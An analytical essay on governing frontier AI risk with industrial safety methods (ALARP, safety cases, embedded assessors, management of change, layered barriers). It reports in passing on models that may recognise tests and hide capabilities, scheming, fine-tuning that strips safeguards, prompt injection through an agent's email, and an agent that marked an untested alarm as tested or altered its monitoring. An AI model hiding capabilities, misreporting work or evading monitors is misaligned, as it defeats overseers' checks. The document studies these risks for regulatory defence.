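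Since 2015, Norwegian petroleum rules have defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, by Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, concludes that companies need to be more cautious when they put AI into offshore operations than they are with established technology, because they know less about how AI fails. Havtil reports finding examples of the opposite, including developers who know little about major accidents and companies that rely too heavily on a person to step in when the system goes wrong.

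The same approach could apply to frontier models. Suppose two developers each estimate 0.02 extra attacks a year, one from a large trial with its current model and the other from a two-hour meeting of five experts. An ordinary ALARP calculation would treat them alike. Under the Norwegian definition, the second developer has the greater risk and should take more precautions or gather more evidence. This would give developers a reason to run trials like the one with the novices. An official would still have to judge how much extra caution to require for a given gap in knowledge.

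A regulator can also act without estimating a probability. When HSE lacks the evidence for a normal assessment, it may construct a credible scenario and act as if it will happen. For example, it can treat a suspected carcinogen as a known one and require strict controls. An AI regulator could assume that someone will try to misuse any model that passes a certain biology test, and specify the safeguards that such a model must have. Developers' own frameworks already use capability thresholds in much this way, but here a public authority would choose the threshold and the safeguards.

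This seems the most workable option for now, because it needs evidence only of what a model can do and how well the safeguards perform. It also resembles HSE's reliance on good practice, which in the chemical industry comes from decades of standards and official guidance. AI regulators have much less to draw on, and a regulator that copied what leading developers do would let them set their own standard. Precaution can also subject thousands of legitimate researchers to needless checks if the assumed attack was never likely.

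### Benefits, extreme losses and competitors

The ALARP test does not clearly account for losses to the public. The court in Edwards weighed the risk against the mine owner's sacrifice. If a safeguard delays a cancer drug by a year, patients bear most of the loss, and it does not appear in the developer's accounts. HSE does consider the public when it makes policy. It notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, and it counts inconvenience and lost choice against a new rule. A company applying ALARP has no clear way to do the same, and it should not make the final decision anyway, because it profits from a generous view of the benefits.

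Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies in those sectors commonly decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing it against the benefits. AI developers still largely decide for themselves, although some parliamentarians have called for a defined level of acceptable risk.

Extreme losses cause a different problem. If HSE's limit for 50 deaths is extended in proportion, an event that killed 50 million people would be tolerable only if its chance was below 1 in 5 billion a year, and no risk model could show that an AI system met that limit. The cost-benefit test fails too, because its result depends on differences between tiny probabilities that nobody can tell apart. At £2 million each, 8 billion lives come to £16 quadrillion, so it would be worth £16 billion a year to remove a one-in-a-million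 yearly chance of human extinction, but only £16 million to remove a one-in-a-billion chance.

HSE accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Britain has banned a few processes outright because nobody could control them with confidence, including the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, which causes cancer. A duty to do what is "practicable", without the word "reasonably", is stricter than ALARP but stops short of a ban. It requires every measure that current knowledge makes possible, whatever it costs, according to slides from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019). Legislators could apply that standard to a short list of AI dangers, such as a model that could help cause a pandemic, and keep ALARP for the rest. This would be expensive, because developers would have to keep adding safeguards even when each new one achieved very little.

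Competition weakens the test for AI developers in a way that it doesn't for chemical plants. The chlorine company's second valve prevents the same number of leaks whatever its rivals do. But if one AI developer checks its virology users, an attacker may go to another developer. If half of attackers did so, the safeguard in the middle case of the invented example would avert 0.25 deaths a year instead of 0.5. Its cost would then be 20 times its benefit, and the developer could refuse to adopt it. Every other developer could make the same argument, so all of them might refuse a measure that would have been worthwhile if they had adopted it together.

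According to the Ministry of Defence slides, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not take a company's size or financial position into account when judging safeguards. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not reject a safeguard on the grounds that it would leave the company short of money in a race. An AI regulator could go further and judge each safeguard as if every developer under its authority had adopted it. Californian companies, for example, could then no longer argue that a safeguard would put them behind one another, but an attacker could still download a capable open-weight model from somewhere else.

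The regulator would also have to choose a baseline for measuring uplift. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success by 0.001, ten models in a row would raise it by 0.01, but comparing each model only with the one before would never show an increase of more than 0.001. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing AI with the ordinary internet. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons are becoming harder for real attacks, because AI use is becoming routine among criminals and few recent cases don't involve it.

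## Can a safety case show that an AI model is safe enough?

Once a regulator has decided how much risk is acceptable, someone has to show that a particular model stays within that limit. Operators of British offshore platforms use a safety case to show that their risks are acceptable, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their own frameworks. But offshore engineers can usually explain why their safeguards will work, while AI developers can often report only that their tests have not found a failure.

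### How an offshore safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, supporting evidence and the context in which the claim is true. Suppose an operator claims that the living quarters on a gas platform would keep the crew alive for an hour during a fire. It argues that the walls would hold back the heat, dampers in the air ducts would shut out the smoke, and everyone could get inside in time. The evidence is furnace tests of the wall panels, maintenance records for the dampers and timed drills. The context includes the number of people on board and the pressure of the gas. If the operator later doubles the pressure, the claim may be false even though the evidence is still accurate.

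The operator submits the case at least six months before production starts, and the regulator's specialists look for gaps in the reasoning. One of them might ask whether the explosion that started the fire could also jam the dampers. The operator then has to produce a better analysis or change the platform, and it cannot start production until the regulator accepts the case. Acceptance doesn't guarantee safety, so inspectors later go offshore to check that the dampers close.

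The regulator also sees an outline of the design much earlier, while it is still cheap to move the living quarters away from the gas.

### A short case for an AI model

An AI developer might claim that, for the next six months, offering a new model to registered users on its own servers will not add unacceptably to the risk that someone releases a pathogen. It could support this claim with three others.

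| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability to help a novice much more than the internet does | Biology tests and a laboratory trial with novices | The model can do more than it did in the tests, perhaps because it recognised them as tests |
| The safeguards hold when users ask for dangerous help | Specialists spent weeks trying to get past them and failed | A user finds a method that the specialists did not try |
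| The company monitors use and would stop a dangerous user | Staff planted fake dangerous conversations, and the monitor caught nearly all of them | An attacker spreads harmless-looking questions over several accounts |

If the first claim is certain, the developer hardly needs the claims about safeguards and monitoring, but the case depends on them if the first is doubtful. Context matters as much as it does offshore. If the developer published the weights, it would lose the safeguards and the monitoring, and only the first claim would be left.

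*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how developers and regulators could use safety cases. Before a major decision, such as a release, the developer would write the case, an independent reviewer would examine it, and the board or a regulator would then decide. Everyone would assume the system was unsafe until the case convinced them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case relies on the first kind of claim. It lists dangerous capabilities, sets a limit for each and offers evidence that the model is below every limit. The sketch treats risk as unacceptable if the model has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. HSE's limit for a single industrial site, scaled in proportion to 1,000 deaths, would be 1 in 100,000 a year, so the sketch is 100 times stricter. Its evidence consists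 of capability tests, attempts by outsiders to provoke dangerous behaviour, expert opinion and forecasts, which could not establish a probability anywhere near as small as 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration and do not say that such a case would be sufficient.

The proposal would still strengthen laws such as SB 53, which let developers set weak thresholds. A frontier safety framework covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers only one. The safety case has to justify the framework as well as show that the company followed it. For example, the developer would have to explain why a model just below its biology threshold is safe enough to release.

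AI companies' existing safety frameworks would be a poor starting point for a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that has not defined acceptable risk has no clear claim for a safety case to prove. The scores measure what companies promised on paper, so some may do better in practice.

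### What safety engineers think is missing

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI safety cases comes from people who have worked on safety cases in other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Developers finish the model, test it for dangerous behaviour and argue from the results that they can release it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one step in showing this.

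They also find AI cases that jump straight from a claim to evidence. One case uses only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Failing 50 hacking tests does not by itself rule out that risk. The case also needs an argument that anyone planning a new kind of attack would have to solve problems similar to those in the tests, and a reviewer would most want to examine that argument.

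Feakins and colleagues present a case study in Goal Structuring Notation, which draws a safety argument as linked boxes. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two dangers below it are that the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and that it only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer has to describe the controls it used while building the model, when releasing it and afterwards.

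For the weapons danger, the developer would first ask whether it could remove the relevant knowledge from the training data. The paper assumes that the developer could not remove all of it, because there is too much data. The developer would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Finally, a named person would accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that is more likely to flatter its users.

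This would let a reviewer ask why the developer had left a virology manual in the training data, a question that might never come up if the reviewer saw only a report on the finished model. But the case study doesn't show how much each control reduces the risk. As an example of risk reduction, the paper cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers in other fields may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. They add that nobody can tell how far AI is from an acceptable rate without knowing what people will use the model for.

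### No model of failure, and too many uses to test

McDermid and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which is that conventional safety cases rest on a causal model of how a system fails. Engineers can start from a known hazard, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose, and work down to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, or start from the valve and work up. They can then add a second valve or an alarm and say which failures it covers. McDermid and colleagues know of no equivalent science for frontier models, which is also why the risks are so hard to calculate.

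A safety case may claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong such a claim can be when nobody has full visibility into a model with millions or billions of weights. An engineer can show that a pump won't deliver more than its motor's power allows, but nobody has found a comparable physical limit on the information about viruses that a language model contains.

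Without a causal model, the developer has to rely heavily on testing. Suppose specialists try 1,000 different ways of getting past a model's safeguards and every one fails. If real attempts resemble the tests, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed. But if users make a million attempts, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 successes. To be equally confident of a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million failed attempts in a row. And attackers choose methods they think the developer hasn't tried, so the real attempts may not resemble the tests.

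Aircraft makers could not use testing to show that they meet their targets either. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. They can claim such low rates because they understand how the system works and can check the design against precise requirements.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that even this understanding fails if engineers set the wrong requirements. They trace failures in modern aircraft to requirements that missed a hazard, and attribute no accidents to errors in checking that a system met its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Engineers find such hazards by studying the setting in which a system will work. A frontier developer doesn't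 know most of the settings in which its model will work, because customers will connect the model to equipment and tasks that the developer has never heard of.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose that developers study some representative uses in detail, both ordinary and catastrophic. This would help the water company from the earlier example, whose agent marked an untested chlorine alarm as tested. It would protect less against someone looking for a use that nobody had studied.

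### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The critics compare AI safety cases with a method whose record is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and no offshore installation in British waters has had an accident on that scale since. But such accidents were rare before 1988 too. Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required new emergency valves on pipelines around the same time, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the safety cases.

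The best-documented failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which had been in service for more than 30 years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, a fire where fuel could reach a hot air duct. He concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

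A frontier developer could easily make the same mistake. By the time it writes its safety case, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, announced a release date and seen earlier models cause no disaster. Its staff would have strong reasons to expect to conclude that the model is safe enough, and they would end up using the case to document that conclusion.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected more generally that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thinks safety cases would harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on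 collecting evidence.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, call complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of the method. To counter these, they recommend writing doubts into the case as "defeaters", like those in the last column of the table above. The developer must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and the record stays in the file so a reviewer can see which doubts the developer considered.

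They also want developers to ask whether each piece of evidence would also fit the opposite conclusion. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous capability, and the model then fails a test for it. Suppose also that a model without the capability would fail 95% of the time. If a model with it would fail only 5% of the time, the reviewer should be 95% confident that the capability is absent. But if a model with it would fail half the time, because it recognises tests or the testers use it badly, the reviewer should be only about 66% confident. A developer that reported only the test result would hide this difference.

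Another remedy is to have a separate team argue that the model is dangerous, and to give the regulator both documents. McDermid and colleagues think this might have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, are more sceptical, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected "risk cases", which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That rejection is a reason to be careful with the term, but it doesn't refute the idea of submitting both documents. An opposing team addresses Leveson's concern, provided that it has the same access as the developer's own staff and isn't penalised for finding problems.

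Some evidence from AI also suggests that writing an argument down helps outsiders find its weak points. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, much as a safety case would, that its models pose little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In safety-case terms, METR accepted the top claim but questioned a step supporting it, which it could do because Anthropic had written that step down.

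### Who would check the case?

The Nimrod safety case had an outside adviser, but the aircraft was still lost. A useful reviewer must be able to see the evidence, understand it and act on any problems they find. In AI, the closest equivalent is an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside the company.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to leave out confidential information.

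METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under these terms, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since a safety review shouldn't speed up a race. Still, readers have to take METR's word for the most important steps, so the published report is closer to an expert's verdict than to a safety case that other experts can check.

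Redaction does not always remove so much. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from the gaps it points out.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, the company named four assessors for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. Its staff have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can read safety case documents and the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether they can see more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI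 refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

| | Offshore regulator | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to enter, demand documents and question staff | Employee-like, by agreement | Selected models, tests and documents for six weeks, by agreement |
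| Publication | Does not normally publish safety cases | Publishes its findings after redactions | Publishes after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to stop the activity | Can refuse acceptance or prohibit operation | None | None |

Some critics think OpenAI has broken a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September that assessors would get employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors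 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the scheme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

Assessors especially need access to staff when they review a safety case, because the document contains only what its writers thought of. An offshore inspector can ask a technician whether the dampers actually close. An assessor at an AI company who meets only approved employees may never hear from the engineer who thinks the monitoring has a gap.

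Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave and an oil company cannot start production over its regulator's objections. METR cannot delay a release, though it can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a bad finding, which may be enough while the company wants to look responsible.

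METR has some defences. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the October assessment, and METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold shows that it is willing to contradict its host. It also publishes more than the offshore regulator normally does. The best arrangement would combine the assessors' openness with the regulator's power to refuse a safety case.

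The number of staff need not be an obstacle. According to Bot Mutiny, the October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of work. If a public authority did an assessment of that size for each of four dangers at each of five companies, twice a year, the 40 assessments would take about 1,100 weeks of work, which 24 people could do in a year. Finding 24 people with the necessary skills at public-sector salaries would be harder than paying them. The authority could also have groups such as METR do the work, as long as it chose the groups and made the final decision.

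Such an authority would have to act well before a model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the recent attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. The developer would therefore need the authority's acceptance before giving a new model wide permissions inside the company, and again before selling it.

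The authority would often have to decide on weak evidence. If it demanded the confidence that aircraft engineers achieve, it would have to refuse almost every capable model. It could instead accept a claim that the model is safe in a more limited setting. A developer that could not show that its safeguards would survive a million attempts by anonymous users might still make a good case for supplying the model to 200 vetted laboratories. Far fewer people would try to defeat the safeguards there, and the developer would know who they were.

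## How does a safety case stay valid when the model keeps changing?

A regulator accepts a safety case for one system in one setting, and both may soon change. Chemical plants change too, and their owners have had procedures for handling changes since a hurried repair destroyed an English factory in 1974. AI developers could copy most of these procedures, but they change their products far more often and have more trouble telling which changes matter.

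### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure in a row of six linked reactors. In March 1974, staff found a two-metre crack in the fifth reactor. Managers decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe. According to Turney, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, workers drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor and made it in about 30 hours. The plant was ready to restart four days after the decision.

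The pipe had a double bend and flexible bellows at each end. Pressure inside it pushed against the bends and exerted a turning force on the assembly, which rested on scaffolding. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* records that nobody did calculations for the bent pipe or the bellows. Later calculations showed that the bellows would probably fail at about 10.3 bar, but the relief valve that protected the plant from excess pressure opened only at 11 bar. The new pipe had therefore made the valve useless as a safeguard, although nobody had changed it.

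The plant normally ran at 8.6 bar, and the pipe held for two months. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping cyclohexane exploded, killing 28 people. The site's mechanical engineer had left early that year, and the electrical engineer coordinating maintenance was not qualified for the role. Engineers still disagree about what raised the pressure that afternoon, but the official inquiry thought the most probable explanation was that the modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant.

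An earlier change had caused the crack. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water had weakened the steel.

### Reviewing a change before making it

Companies now follow a procedure called management of change. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the American standard, exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old valve's specification. Before any other change to the process, the company must consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The company then updates its documents and trains the affected staff before restarting. If the change is significant, it also checks that the new equipment matches the design.

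Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, adds that good systems give temporary changes an expiry date and track unfinished work until it is done. Many sites also have a shorter emergency procedure for nights and weekends, followed by a full assessment. But Mundy doubts that a review would necessarily have caught the danger of the cooling water, because reviewers would have needed to understand both the water's chemistry and how steel corrodes.

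Small changes can add up, so companies also review the whole analysis periodically. OSHA requires this at least every five years, as COMAH does for safety reports. COMAH's regulation on the *Review of safety reports* also requires an earlier review when new facts justify one. The operator must review the report and send any revised parts to the authority before making a modification that could have significant consequences. Elements' *Making Changes at COMAH Sites* (2021) notes that "significant" is subjective.

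At the recent pace of releases, a developer would replace its model more than 20 times between two five-yearly reviews. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 twelve weeks later, on 5 March 2026. The requirement for an early review before a significant change is therefore the more useful rule to borrow, provided that developers can recognise such a change.

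### Which changes to a model are material?

| Change | Is it material? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | The old test results describe a different model |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, until tests show otherwise | Further training can weaken earlier safety training |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation | Yes, if the edit affects what the model may do or refuse | The same weights can behave very differently under new instructions |
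| New tools or permissions | Yes, if they let the model affect something new | A mistake that was harmless in text may become an action |
| More computation at run time | Yes, above the amount used in testing | The model may solve problems that it failed in the tests |
| More users | Yes, if the case relies on who or how many they are | More people will try to defeat the safeguards |

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a replacement in kind might be moving an unchanged model to another data centre with the same security. Few other changes are as easy to dismiss. Engineers can check a plant's drawings to see what a new pipe connects to, but AI developers have no comparable record of which behaviours depend on which of a model's weights.

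*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites four studies from 2023 on how fine-tuning undermines safety training. In one, Qi and colleagues removed much of the protection from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, so a company might weaken them by accident.

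Changing a model's instructions can matter as much as changing the model itself. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The company blamed an update, not the underlying model. The update had given Grok instructions such as not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

More users can raise the risk without any technical change. If one attempt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 10,000 attempts a month would produce about one success every eight years, while 10 million would produce ten a month.

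### An agent gets an email account

The water company from the earlier example uses an agent to update maintenance records. If the company then gives the agent an email account to arrange contractor visits, several claims in its safety case no longer hold, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

| Claim | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the version the supplier tested | Survives | The weights are the same |
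| Only staff can give the agent instructions | Fails | Anyone can email it, and a message may contain instructions |
| The agent refuses harmful instructions | Needs new tests | The old tests did not hide instructions in a contractor's invoice |
| A supervisor can reverse any mistake | Fails | The supervisor can restore a record but cannot recall an email |
| A supervisor can see everything the agent does | Survives only if the log includes emails | The existing log covers only maintenance records |
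| The company can switch the agent off | Survives | The switch still works, though it can't undo what the agent has sent |

The fifth claim also assumes that the agent leaves the log alone (the next section deals with agents that altered their own monitoring).

The company could keep much of its safety case valid by giving the agent less access to email. If the agent could only draft messages for a person to send, and could not read incoming mail, outsiders would have no new way to instruct it, and the person could stop a bad message. If the company wanted the agent to have full email access for only a week, it should set an end date, as Mundy recommends for temporary changes to a plant.

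### Tying claims to live measurements

A safety case can also become wrong while the system stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that somebody may discover a new way past the safeguards, or other parts of an attack may become easier. The people responsible for the case need some way to notice these changes.

A dynamic safety case is one that engineers update throughout a system's life. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015, and Cârlan and colleagues adapted it to frontier AI in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 proposal as using software to link each claim to measurements called safety performance indicators and to help people revise the case when the evidence changes. For example, the claim that a monitor catches dangerous conversations might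 require it to catch at least 95% of the fake ones that staff plant. If the rate fell below 95%, the software would flag that claim and every claim that depends on it.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how such a measurement could change confidence in a claim. Their example is a vision system for cars that found 2,334 traffic cones in testing and missed 106. From r successes and s failures, they calculate belief in the claim as r/(r + s + 2), disbelief as s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty as 2/(r + s + 2). For the cones, these are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the test data may not be representative.

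Simply adding new results to the old ones would reveal a fault too slowly. Ten more misses in a row would lower the detection rate only from 95.7% to 95.3%. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that shifts confidence from belief to disbelief as soon as the system breaches its threshold, then rebuilds belief gradually while the system performs well.

They could count the missed cones because their simulator recorded where every cone was. An AI developer doesn't know how many dangerous conversations its monitor has missed, so fewer alerts could mean that users are behaving better or that the monitor has stopped working. Planting dangerous conversations helps the developer tell which, but only for the kinds of danger its staff thought to plant.

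Events can also trigger updates to the safety case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer could then reuse most of the old argument by showing that it had followed its change procedure, that the new version of the model performed no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the live indicators had stayed within preset limits.

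Their test for "no worse" requires only no statistically significant decline, which is too easy to pass. If the old version gave in to 2 of 200 attempts to get past its safeguards and the new one gave in to 6, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though the failure rate might have tripled. The developer should have to show that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. It should also compare each version with a fixed earlier one, or a series of small declines could pass unnoticed.

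### What the law requires after an update

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes fairly close to COMAH's rule. A signatory must update its model report when it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation at run time. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing it. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed.

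The Code also makes exceptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory does not need outside evaluators for a model already shown to be comparably safe. This is sensible for a smaller, weaker version of an assessed model. But the developer can make the comparison without an outsider checking it, and an error could exempt a more dangerous model from outside evaluation.

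California requires less. A developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the updated model (Mayer Brown, 2025). *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the report only if the model is "substantially modified", a phrase it does not define. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that standard, so a company could write a definition that excludes new tools and system prompts. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

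Neither set of rules would affect the water company much, because it remains a customer even after it gives its agent an email account.

### Can anyone review a case that keeps changing?

Constant updating could defeat independent review, because outsiders would always be reading an old version. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people worked about one day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. At the pace of releases in early 2026, a developer could have replaced the model before they finished.

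The delay was partly due to staffing. The review took about four person-months, which six full-time reviewers could complete in roughly three weeks. The published case's unclear limits were a harder problem. The reviewers could not tell whether it covered the model's tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a small team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without those limits, nobody could say whether giving the model an email account would invalidate the case. The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks according to the case.

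One answer is for the reviewer to approve a range of operation in advance. OSHA requires chemical companies to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and operators can make adjustments within those limits. American law has allowed something similar for medical devices since 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. Once the regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

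The range for the water company's agent might specify which contractors the agent can email, how many messages it can send in a day and which records it can edit. The reviewer would approve these limits once and then check a sample of the changes made within them. This would preserve independent review, as long as the company could not widen the range by itself.

Setting a range for the model's weights is harder. In their sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for some further training, measured against 10% of the original compute. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must write a new case. This reasonably allows for growing capability, but it doesn't protect the safeguards. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples and almost no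 compute. Whenever the weights change, a reviewer should therefore recheck the claims that depend on the model's behaviour, but could keep the parts of the case about permissions and logs.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If users find a way to make the model give instructions for building a weapon, the developer should fix the flaw within hours and have the change reviewed afterwards, as chemical sites do with emergency changes. Mundy warns that a slow procedure can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it.

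The water company also needs to know when its supplier changes the model. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may update models without notice, which could invalidate the company's safety case. The company's contract should let it keep using the version it has reviewed until it has checked the next one, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

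## Do layers of protection work against a hazard that adapts?

A safeguard can also lose its value because somebody is working to defeat it. When chemical engineers calculate how much protection several barriers give together, their standard method assumes that the hazard does not adapt to the barriers. That assumption holds for chlorine but not for a criminal with an AI model, and it may not hold for the model itself.

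### Multiplying the barriers

Engineers use layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, would get past every barrier and cause an accident. They multiply the event's yearly frequency by each barrier's probability of failing when needed.

Suppose a valve at the chlorine site sticks open once every ten years, causing a storage tank to start overfilling. An alarm should prompt an operator to stop the flow. If that fails, an automatic shut-off should close another valve. If that fails too, a relief system should carry the excess gas to a scrubber that neutralises it. With the invented figures in the middle column below, the accident happens once in 100,000 years.

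The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. Suppose one overworked technician maintains all three. If the alarm fails, the technician has probably neglected the other two barriers as well, and each might have an even chance of failing.

| | Independent barriers | Barriers with shared poor maintenance |
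|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks open | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Automatic shut-off fails | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.5 |
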